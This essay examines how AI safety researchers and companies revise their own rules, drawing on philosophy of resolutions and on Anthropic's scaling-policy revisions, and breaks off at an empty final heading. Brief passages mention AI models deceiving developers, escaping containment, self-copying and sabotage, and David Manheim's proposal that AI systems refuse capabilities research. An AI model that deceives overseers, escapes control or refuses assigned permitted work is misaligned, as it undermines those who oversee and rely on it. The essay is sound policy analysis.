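# Revising personal and organizational rules in AI safety as circumstances change

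## Which rules are at issue and how a rule goes out of date

People who work on reducing the risks of advanced AI often set themselves simple rules. For example, a researcher might decide not to make AI systems more powerful, an institute might keep its more worrying ideas private, and an advocate might stay away from government. Many of these rules date from 2020 or 2022, when the best systems could do far less than they can now and public debate about their dangers had barely begun.

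Someone who adopted one of these rules back then has to decide in late 2026 whether to keep it, and could easily make a mistake either way. Keeping a rule whose reasons no longer apply can waste years of a career or block work that would help. Dropping it may be a sound response to new facts or a response to a good salary offer, and the person deciding is badly placed to tell which.

A rule here is a standing decision about what to do in a class of cases, which its holder follows without weighing each case separately. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer based an account of rules on that last feature. According to Judith Wagner DeCew's review of his book, a rule is an entrenched generalization, which controls the decision even where its underlying justification fails. For example, a 55-mile-an-hour limit binds a good driver on an empty road. Schauer does not consider that a defect in the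 rule, but such cases raise the question of whether to keep or revise it.

### Three personal rules and a corporate one

One common rule is to avoid capabilities work, meaning research or engineering that makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its purpose. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) noted that not actively speeding up AI was already a popular position among people who feared extinction from it. The reason for the rule is that safety research is slow, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues, and each advance in capability leaves less time for it. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), Nate Soares proposed a narrow version, asking people to stop pushing the frontier directly and for its own sake. He exempted alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) that advances capabilities as an unwanted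 side effect, and added that the request was not meant to last forever.

Another rule is to stay quiet about information hazards, which are risks of harm from the spread of true information. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, explained its strict version in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI feared that its theoretical insights might help people build stronger systems, and it could not tell in advance which ones would. Conjecture, an AI safety company, later published an internal policy that sorts every project as secret, private or public. Conjecture argues for keeping the list of people who know each secret short because, if each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so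 is about 21 percent.

The third rule is to keep away from governments. Grace described it as closer to a taboo than a written policy, and collected the reasons people gave for it. They argued that careful countries and companies would lose a race to reckless ones, that regulators did not understand the technology, and that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies.

Companies publish their own rules as safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted twelve developers with such frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the if-then commitment as a key part of them. This is a promise to have given safeguards in place if an AI model reaches a given capability. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then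 Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, works through an example. If a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from extracting that advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

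### Why people adopt rules instead of judging each case

Judging each case on its merits requires forecasts, and the forecasts are poor. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) recorded in May, Benjamin Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours laid out three scenarios, ranging from AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A researcher who wants to know whether one more job at one company does harm would need some idea of which scenario will happen. According to Living Economics, the economist Ronald Heiner argued that people's behavior becomes more limited and predictable as uncertainty grows. The drawback is that a small repertoire leaves out actions that would have worked well under rare conditions. This drawback could be serious for AI, since the rare conditions may be the ones that matter.

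Judgment is also biased in a known direction. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) points to the investment money, publications and prestige that reward capabilities work. With so many people looking for reasons why such work is good for safety, they will find plausible ones before anyone finds the replies. One group can also go ahead without the agreement of the rest. Conjecture concluded that the case for such work should be overwhelming, not merely convincing. This is a reason to give plausibility less weight than usual, which is roughly what a rule does, though it does not show that any particular argument for capabilities work is wrong.

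A rule can also save attention. MIRI reported that its researchers had been shying away from ideas when they had not yet thought through the implications for capabilities. Once the default was not to publish, they could have an idea first and worry about publishing it later.

The remaining reason is reliance, which means that other people make decisions because they expect someone to keep a rule. Conjecture, for example, expected that two organizations with similar secrecy policies could talk more freely, since each would know what the other would do with what it heard. Reliance is real but hard to document. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, a critic in the discussion of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) wrote that people had made career decisions based on that commitment. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, guessed that there was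 some truth in such claims but had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

### Revision, exception, reinterpretation and violation

A hypothetical researcher wrote in 2022, "I will not do capabilities work." In November 2026, an AI company offers her a contract to speed up the software that trains its models. She could end up doing the work in four quite different ways.

She might revise the rule. A revision is an open change to a rule's text or scope that applies to all later cases. She decides the old wording was too broad, replaces it with "I will not do capabilities work on the largest models," tells the colleagues who knew the old version, and checks that this company's models are small enough. From then on she has to turn down offers that the new wording excludes, even attractive ones.

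She might instead make an exception, also called a waiver, which is permission to depart from the rule in one case while it stays in force. For example, she might take this contract if the faster software would let an outside safety team finish its tests before the model's release. The rule would still apply to the next offer. Because the rule is her own, she can grant the exception herself, which makes exceptions easy to make.

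When she reinterprets a rule, she keeps the wording but changes what she thinks it requires. She concludes that training speed is a matter of efficiency, and that "capabilities work" never covered it.

Or she might plainly violate the rule, signing the contract while believing that the rule forbids it and changing nothing.

Reinterpretation is the hardest of the four to police, partly because it is often legitimate. A short rule does not settle every case. In a comment under Soares's request, a job-seeker asked whether it covered front-end work at OpenAI, or infrastructure at a company behind the frontier. Another reader replied that applications of existing AI were fine but that front-end and infrastructure jobs at a company advancing capabilities were not. That answer is not in Soares's text. When the boundary is this blurry, someone who wants a job can usually find a reading of the rule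 that permits it. The boundary was already blurry in August 2022, when the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) compared the AI world to a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties.

The word "open" in the definition of revision also matters, especially for companies. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed the text of a framework file but kept the same web address or version label. Readers who downloaded the document before and after such a change would hold different rules with the same name. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes how, without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders have trouble telling adaptation from weakening.

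### Four ways a rule goes out of date

**A rule's factual premise can fail.** MIRI long aimed its outreach at technical audiences and had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. After ChatGPT's release and a year of public debate, MIRI reported in its 2024 strategy update that policymakers and the public had been more receptive than it expected, and it moved policy and communications ahead of research. But a premise's failure doesn't prove the opposite, and MIRI still thought policy work very unlikely to succeed, only less unlikely than its other plans. A premise can also weaken without failing. In 2018 MIRI granted that its worry about leaking useful insights mattered less if AGI was close, because the insights would have little time to influence anyone. It kept its results private anyway because it did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

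**A rule can go out of date when other people defeat or achieve its purpose.** Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and the delay slowed progress considerably. Once the idea was public, AI companies trained their models to use it, and keeping quiet about it no longer protected anything. Other people can also achieve what a rule was meant to do. Suppose a company had resolved to publish a safety framework whatever its rivals did. California now requires large developers to publish one, so the resolution adds little unless it goes further than the law.

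**The rule becomes harder to keep.** The same job-seeker also wondered about working at a hedge fund that invests in AI, or as an engineer at Google on products unrelated to AI, and complained that too many things now involve AI in some way. A rule against contributing to AI progress can exclude more and more jobs over the years even if its wording stays the same. MIRI, by contrast, put off its secrecy rule for years because it expected the rule to hamper hiring, feedback and funding, and adopted it once money seemed less scarce. If it is fair to adopt a rule because it has become easier to keep, it is also fair to reconsider one that has become harder to keep, although anyone looking for an excuse to drop the rule would give this reason first.

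**A rule can meet a situation its author never pictured.** In 2022, someone promising not to do capabilities work would have pictured a person writing code or running experiments. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim observes that the leading companies plan for AI systems to take over the key tasks of that research. It is unclear whether the old promise covers someone who supervises such systems, or who builds the safety tools that make them dependable enough to use. Anyone who made the promise must decide what it means before they can keep it. Manheim would extend the refusal to the AI systems themselves.

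### How fast the ground moves

When Anthropic wrote its policy in September 2023, language models were "essentially chat interfaces," as Anthropic (2026) recalled when it announced the policy's third version in February 2026. By then they could browse the web, write and run code, operate a computer and carry out long tasks by themselves. In May 2025 the company had switched on stricter safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. Nine months later it reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

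That last detail is a problem for anyone who wants to revise a rule on good evidence, because the evidence describes a model that is no longer the strongest. The documents change quickly as well. Zhu's September 2026 collection holds nine versions of Anthropic's scaling policy, the first published about three years earlier. A separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has an interest in portraying change as fast, because fast change makes frequent revision look more reasonable.

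A change in circumstances doesn't always count against a rule. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise someone might have made in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive behavior or pretended to share their developers' aims. The essay argues that models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, so companies should now pause. On that reading, the past six years have brought the rule into force, though companies may be tempted to call it outdated now that following it would require a sacrifice.

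There are five main views about how revision should work. One is that nobody should reopen a rule while under pressure to break it, because judgment is least reliable then. Another is that people should revise a rule whenever the reasons for it no longer hold, and defend the change in public, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy. Some would rather write a date into the rule, so that it lapses or comes up for review on a schedule set in advance. Others would name in advance the observable events that will change what the rule requires. Still others think the holder of a rule should not decide alone, and that the people who relied on it, or outsiders with nothing to gain, should have a say.

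## The case for refusing to reopen a rule under pressure

People usually want to reopen a rule when keeping it has begun to mean losing something, such as a job, a grant or a lead over a competitor, so they have a stake in the answer. People who hold the firm view conclude that nobody should revise a rule at that moment, however good the argument for revision looks, because a person under pressure would probably find a convincing argument whether or not revision was right.

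Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a blunt case for this view in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). He defined an ethical injunction as a rule against doing something even when it seems to be the right thing to do. His first example was an AI system still under construction. Its programmers might want it to shut down if it ever concludes that it should deceive them, since a fault in its goals is more likely to produce that conclusion than sound reasoning is. The shutdown has to be automatic, because a system that stopped to recalculate would use the same faulty goals. Yudkowsky argued that people are in a similar position because they run on "corrupted hardware." Someone who concludes that they should rob banks for the greater good is more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception.

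Suppose a rule becomes burdensome on 100 occasions, and breaking it would be right on five of them. The person following it recognizes all five, but also wrongly talks himself into breaking it on 19 of the other 95. He is then right in only five of the 24 cases where he feels convinced, or about 21 percent. Refusing every time is the better policy unless missing a good exception does nearly four times as much harm as making a bad one.

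Yudkowsky's other reason was that some actions occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the decider doesn't know about. He argued that even if a careful person allowed for both problems and recalculated, the new calculation might be corrupted too, and that people should work out whether they are smarter than their ethics before they are really tempted. He also noticed that the people who came to him having argued their way out of a rule always moved toward leniency, although a more complicated world might just as well call for stricter rules. This was his impression, and he did not count cases.

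Yudkowsky's examples are murder, bank robbery and self-deception, where real exceptions are rare. Even in these cases, he doubted that he could endorse injunctions that hold whatever a person comes to believe. During World War II, Knut Haukelid and three others sabotaged a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German atomic program, and did not warn the watchman who had let them stay aboard. Eighteen people died, and Yudkowsky could not bring himself to condemn the sabotage. Taking a job at an AI company is much less clearly wrong than murder, so anyone applying his argument to that choice needs some way to tell which reasons for reopening a rule deserve suspicion.

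### Changing one's mind and weakness of will

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton offers an argument for refusing to reopen a rule under pressure. Philosophers have traditionally called people weak-willed when they act against their best judgment. Holton imagines a man who is convinced he should give up meat but keeps eating it. The man is weak-willed if he has vowed many times to stop and given in each time. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, he is inconsistent, but most people wouldn't call him weak-willed.

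Holton's account centers on resolutions, which are intentions people form partly to hold out against desires they expect to have. Weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those desires. Someone who drops a resolution after becoming convinced that its premise was false has changed their mind. Holton does not call that weakness, even if the new conviction is unreasonable, as long as the conviction is not a rationalization set off by the desires.

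People can't easily tell whether they meet that condition, because temptation often changes what they believe. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman (2016) describes Holton's explanation, which is that people who expect to give in dislike the thought of acting against their own judgment, so they change the judgment. A smoker who breaks a resolution to quit has often decided that this cigarette is fine. He may be sincere, so sincerity is poor evidence that he changed his mind for a good reason.

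Holton advises against reconsidering a resolution at all, because doing so suspends it while the question is open. He compares this to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. He recommends what he calls rehearsal, which means reminding oneself of the resolution, and perhaps of the reasons for it, without suspending it. He cites experiments in which Walter Mischel told children that they could have one cookie whenever they rang a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to come in. Children who could see either reward did far worse than children who could see neither. The successful ones covered their eyes, sang to themselves or took a nap. Holton thinks the sight of the cookies made children reconsider, though he concedes that such evidence is open to other readings. A researcher's equivalent of looking away might be to decline an interview instead of attending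 it with an open mind.

### A well-paid offer

On Holton's account, anyone who wants to reopen a rule can ask whether they adopted it to resist the reason they now have, or whether they did not foresee that reason.

Suppose the researcher who wrote "I will not do capabilities work" in 2022 now receives an offer from a leading AI company at four times her salary. She can think of several reasons to accept: the money would help her family, the colleagues are excellent, someone else will take the job if she refuses, and she might have some influence from inside. She could have listed all of these in 2022, and she adopted the rule because she expected to find them persuasive one day. She therefore fails the test if she reopens the rule for any of them.

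She might also have a reason she did not foresee. She based her rule on the premise that each additional engineer speeds up AI. Suppose she learns that the company's AI systems now do nearly all of the engineering, so one more person makes almost no difference. If that is true, the premise no longer holds, and revising the rule would count as changing her mind.

Holton's condition about rationalization still applies, and the timing can help her judge whether she meets it. The offer probably didn't cause her doubt if she learned about the company's AI systems in the spring and had already begun to question her rule, but it probably did if she went looking for such facts in the week after the offer arrived. She could also ask whether the new fact would persuade her to take the same job at her present salary, and whether she would now tell a younger colleague to apply.

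Her estimate of how dangerous AI is may fall as well. The philosopher Sarah Paul (2015) writes about "epistemic temptation," the temptation to abandon a belief, and argues that people can resist it partly by an act of will and are rationally permitted to do so. On that view, the researcher may decline to rethink the danger while the offer is open. Declining for a few weeks does little harm, but declining for years would shut out evidence she needs, particularly about a technology that changes this quickly.

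The offer and the new fact may arrive in the same month, and she may be unable to tell which one is making her want to change the rule. Someone who holds the firm view could advise her to decline this offer and reconsider the rule later, when no offer is pending. If the new fact is real, she has lost one job and can take the next. That loss is small if offers keep coming, but large if this was the only position where she could have done much good.

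Asking how she will feel afterward is less useful. According to Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), Bratman proposed that sticking to a resolution is rational if the person would be glad in the end to have kept it and would regret having dropped it. Holton's counterexample is Yuri, who loves two women and vows commitment to whichever one he is with. He clearly ought to choose one and stay with her, but he would regret both choices or neither, depending on whether he is discontented or contented. The test fails in the same way for a researcher who would be happy in either career, however much harm the job would do.

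The wording of the rule affects how easily she can apply the test. Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, observes that resolutions typically name intentional acts, such as torture, murder or theft. But whether something counts as capabilities work depends on its effects, and a tempted person can always forecast small effects. Soares's request not to push the frontier for its own sake depends on purpose instead. She would not have to forecast effects, but she would have to judge her own motives, which temptation can also distort.

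### How small revisions add up

Even if she passes the test and revises the rule only slightly, she may face another offer next year. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) explains why a series of small, sensible changes can lead to a terrible result. Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. He might reasonably plan to stop after five pills, but by the time he decides about the sixth, he cares a little less about pacifism than he did when he made the plan. If he is always comfortable with becoming 5 percent worse than he already is, he ends up rampaging through Delhi.

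Drift can also happen when nobody's values change, if people compare each new version of a rule only with the one before it. Eugene Volokh (2022) names this kind of slope in the title of *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for 100 days before release, then cuts the period by 10 percent seven times. The period falls to 90 days, then 81, and after the seventh cut it is about 48. A board that would have rejected a single cut from 100 days to 48 may approve every step. Seven revisions is a realistic number, given how often Anthropic has reissued its scaling policy, although the number of versions doesn't show whether each change loosened or tightened the policy.

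The loss is this large because all seven revisions shortened the period. If three of them had lengthened it by 10 percent instead, the company would still be testing for about 87 days. The shorter period is not necessarily a mistake, because testing may have become faster. The calculation shows only that a series of small revisions can cut a safeguard in half without the company ever deciding to do so.

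Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence," a boundary that stands out from other possible boundaries and that people commit in advance to defending. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Alexander's other example is a computer game that he means to stop playing at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10 they seem worth it again. But if midnight is the only natural stopping point, his choice is between stopping then and perhaps playing all night. "No capabilities work" is also a fairly natural stopping point, more so than "no capabilities work on the largest models," which requires someone to decide every year which models are the largest.

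An easier protection is to compare each proposed change with the original rule as well as the current one. The company's board would then see the seventh revision as a cut from 100 days to 48.

### What an earlier self would have promised

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* extends this comparison to promises that nobody made, using an imagined promise from 2020 to pause. It proposes asking what one would have promised a few years ago to do on seeing today's AI, and then doing it. The conditions for pausing include deceptive behavior, escape from containment in a toy example, and some ability to carry out tasks independently as an agent. The pause would last at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. The essay argues that a system that looks dangerous is reason enough to pause, even if nobody is sure that it is dangerous, in reply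 to people who doubt that models have really met the conditions.

The appeal of a 2020 perspective is that people then had not yet got used to today's models. A person who has watched models improve month by month may no longer notice how alarming they would once have seemed.

But someone in 2020 could also have been wrong about what the warning signs meant. They might have listed agency because they imagined that any system able to act by itself would pursue its own goals. Models now act by themselves for long stretches, but much of this is routine work that users asked for, so agency is weaker evidence of danger than that person would have expected. Deceptive behavior has proved a more reliable warning sign because it directly undermines the tests people use to decide whether a model is safe. The same person could also have been too relaxed and left out dangers that nobody had thought of.

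Hindsight can also distort the 2020 promise, because people are writing it today. Those who favor a pause can pick conditions that models have already met. The researcher with a job offer may remember being more easygoing than she was. Old emails, blog posts and talks, where they exist, would be better evidence than memory.

*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests that a person whose judgment has shifted can treat the shift as a disagreement with their earlier self, and take that self's view seriously without simply obeying it. The researcher had no job offer to distract her in 2022, but by 2026 she knows far more about AI. It seems reasonable to trust her earlier judgment on how much risk is too much, and her later judgment on how much risk a given model poses.

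### When keeping a rule is irrational

The main objection to the firm view is that a rule is only as good as the reasons for it, so it is irrational to keep the rule when those reasons no longer apply. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called keeping such a rule "superstitious rule-worship." He saw no sense in someone who keeps promises because doing so usually has good consequences also keeping one when they can see that breaking it would be better.

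Michael Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives the standard reply, which is to judge the habit of not reconsidering instead of each decision separately. People have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others, so plans would be of little use to anyone who kept reopening them. If a habit of leaving plans alone serves someone well over the long run, following it can be reasonable even when reconsidering would have led to a better choice. Holton adds in his lecture notes that it is irrational to keep a resolution after reconsidering it and deciding that revising it would be rational, but not necessarily irrational to keep it without ever reconsidering.

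The reply is strongest where other people rely on the rule. LessWrong's *ethical injunction* entry gives the example of a priest who hears a murderer's confession. Revealing the confession looks worthwhile in that one case, but if murderers knew priests made such exceptions, they would not confess, and the priest would have nothing to reveal. Two organizations that share secrets under similar policies are in much the same position, since neither would have told the other its secrets if it had expected an exception.

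Some philosophers doubt that people can follow such a policy. In Holton's account, a resolution includes a second intention not to reconsider the first. Liberman argues that whatever tempts a person to drop the first intention tempts them equally to drop the second, and proposes replacing the second with a desire. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) objects that a desire works no better, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. If both objections are right, a private decision not to reconsider will often fail, which is a reason to involve a friend, as Gandhi did.

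Bratman himself thinks a person must reconsider a plan when dropping it would obviously be worth the trouble, unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgment. A large salary offer is such a reason, but when new evidence arrives without any offer, refusing to reconsider the rule is just stubbornness.

A puzzle by Gregory Kavka helps to separate the two. A billionaire will pay someone a fortune on Tuesday if, on Monday, they sincerely intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin on Wednesday. By Wednesday they have the money and no reason to drink. In his review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Carl Ginet explains how this differs from giving up smoking. Both people expect their judgment to change, but the smoker already regards the change as a mistake, while the person facing the toxin already regards it as correct. The researcher can ask what she would have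 thought in 2022 of a later change in her own judgment. She would have called it a mistake to decide that capabilities work was harmless because it paid well. But if someone had asked her then whether the rule should still apply once AI systems did all the engineering, she might well have said no.

The earlier numbers change in the same way if the world has changed so much that breaking the rule is now right on 50 occasions out of 100. Suppose its holder recognizes all 50 and wrongly talks himself into breaking it on another 10, a fifth of the rest. He is then right 50 of the 60 times he breaks the rule, or 83 percent, although he is as easy to tempt as before. If he always refused, he would avoid 10 bad decisions but miss 50 good ones.

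He still has to decide whether the world has changed that much, and temptation can distort that judgment too. An individual can often wait to reconsider a rule until nobody is offering him anything. A company racing its competitors may always be under pressure, so if it refuses to reopen its rules under pressure, it may never reopen them.

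## The case for revising on the merits: Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy while racing other AI companies, when people who hold the firm view would have advised against changing it. People who favor revising on the merits accept the timing, provided that the reasons for the old policy no longer held and the company defended the change in public. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023 and explained each revision, so outsiders can follow in some detail how this approach has worked.

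### Nine versions in three years

The first version of the policy took effect in September 2023. It tied levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it could not yet say what models several generations away would need.

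The policy had force because it required Anthropic to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But Anthropic could always revise the policy. According to Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, the text warned from the start that the company might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

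The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every version so far:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Doubles the interval between evaluations; replaces fixed tests with a duty to argue that models are well short of each threshold; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
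| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Replaces the implied commitment to pause with industry recommendations, a roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
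| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gives the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in outside review |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the automated-research threshold again; guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current one on December 2, 2026.

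Version 2.0 followed a review of Anthropic's first year under the policy. The company found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. It began tracking the missing techniques but replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates because it could not yet predict margins with confidence.

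Anthropic invited suspicion by missing a testing deadline by three days and then doubling the interval between tests to six months. But if testers really were rushing, six months was a better interval, and the overrun helped Anthropic discover this. To know whether they were rushing, outsiders would have to compare the tests from before and after the change.

A more important change in version 2.0 concerned models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Finding these abilities in a model would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards under version 1.0, but under version 2.0 it led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new approach more flexible but kept the pause,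 the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The timing of version 2.2 looks worse, because Anthropic loosened the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 into practice. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model.

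This argument is plausible, but a company that could not meet its standard in time would have made the same change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that some people had expected ASL-3 to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access from stealing a model. He thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available. The argument and the deadline both favored a narrower standard, so nobody outside the company can tell which one led to the change.

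By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds. On February 10 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy.

### What Anthropic put in place of the pause

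In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. It writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The two differ most for AI systems that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system be able to argue strongly that nobody, including a hacker backed by a leading state, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. The developer's internal controls should bind everyone, up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, examine its models' behavior systematically and keep central records of all critical development work, which AI systems will search for worrying behavior by employees or other AI systems.

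Anthropic sets its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it publishes and grades but does not treat as binding. One goal, due by January 1, 2027, was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Some other goals were easier, such as launching its security research projects, which Anthropic marked as achieved in April and replaced with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Anthropic also says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it fell short. Outsiders can check this because Anthropic keeps old versions of the Roadmap online.

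The third new element is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, the company must assess the danger that remains after safeguards, discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits of its models justify the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes how the policy had changed since the previous report.

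The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports give Anthropic a way to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. That is new and could help a government that wants to act, but a report cannot stop anything by itself. GovAI also notes that if Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by the risk that other companies create anyway, its board and the Trust must approve the report. An outside party must review a report that is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI calls a very high bar.

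Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good. Both commitments depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not know enough.

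### Karnofsky's argument

In 2023 Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, develop the idea of scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and says that in February he began pushing for what became version 3.0, so the change took about a year. He wanted scaling policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks. Getting one company to pause voluntarily was never a core goal for him.

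Karnofsky's argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* begins with the difficulty of writing good commitments in advance. A binding commitment meant to prevent bad decisions will instead make good ones harder if its author predicted the future poorly. The old policy implied that Anthropic would protect its most advanced models from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capability levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defenses by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that called the most demanding security standard "currently not possible."

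Even commitments that a company can meet may misdirect its efforts. Karnofsky had urged Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it. He now worries that this focus drew effort away from many duller security improvements. He also expects that employees who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording but neglect its purpose, and that burdensome rules with small benefits will turn people against safety work in general.

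Karnofsky still thinks commitments can be useful. The ASL-3 requirement to resist jailbreaks was demanding but proved achievable, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without it. The work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal helped settle arguments among them. He thinks most of the pressure came from the embarrassment of missing that goal, and little from the threat of having to stop training, so he expects a non-binding Roadmap to work. He compares it to running a 5K, which he runs faster when he aims for a personal record than for a world record.

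Another argument for the revision is that the old policy made honest assessment harder. Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

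This complicates the argument for refusing to reopen a rule under pressure. A strict rule protects against biased judgment only if it is obvious when the rule applies. If someone has to judge whether it applies, a severe penalty gives them a reason to decide that it does not. The February decision about Opus 4.6 shows how much can depend on judgment, although Karnofsky was worried about higher thresholds than the one at issue there. Crossing that lower threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and the company published a report on sabotage risks anyway.

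Karnofsky uses "grey zone" for the gap between being unable to show that risk is low and being able to show convincingly that it is high. When he and METR first promoted scaling policies, they imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing much risk, but late enough that its warnings would have a realistic chance of persuading governments to act. Anthropic's inconclusive evidence on biological weapons suggested that no single line would meet both conditions.

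Karnofsky expects companies to remain in the grey zone for a long time. He predicts that a company that paused alone there would look deluded, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that drops back may lose influence over whether everyone slows down. He can imagine future circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he has very little confidence that he could specify them in advance.

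Finally, he asks critics to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad. He accepts that revisions should meet some friction, though somewhat less than this one did. He also disagrees that Anthropic should have waited until a model was about to cross a threshold. He writes that the old policy was distorting the company's work every day, and that a last-minute change would have looked much more like the start of a race to the bottom.

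### Was the new policy better?

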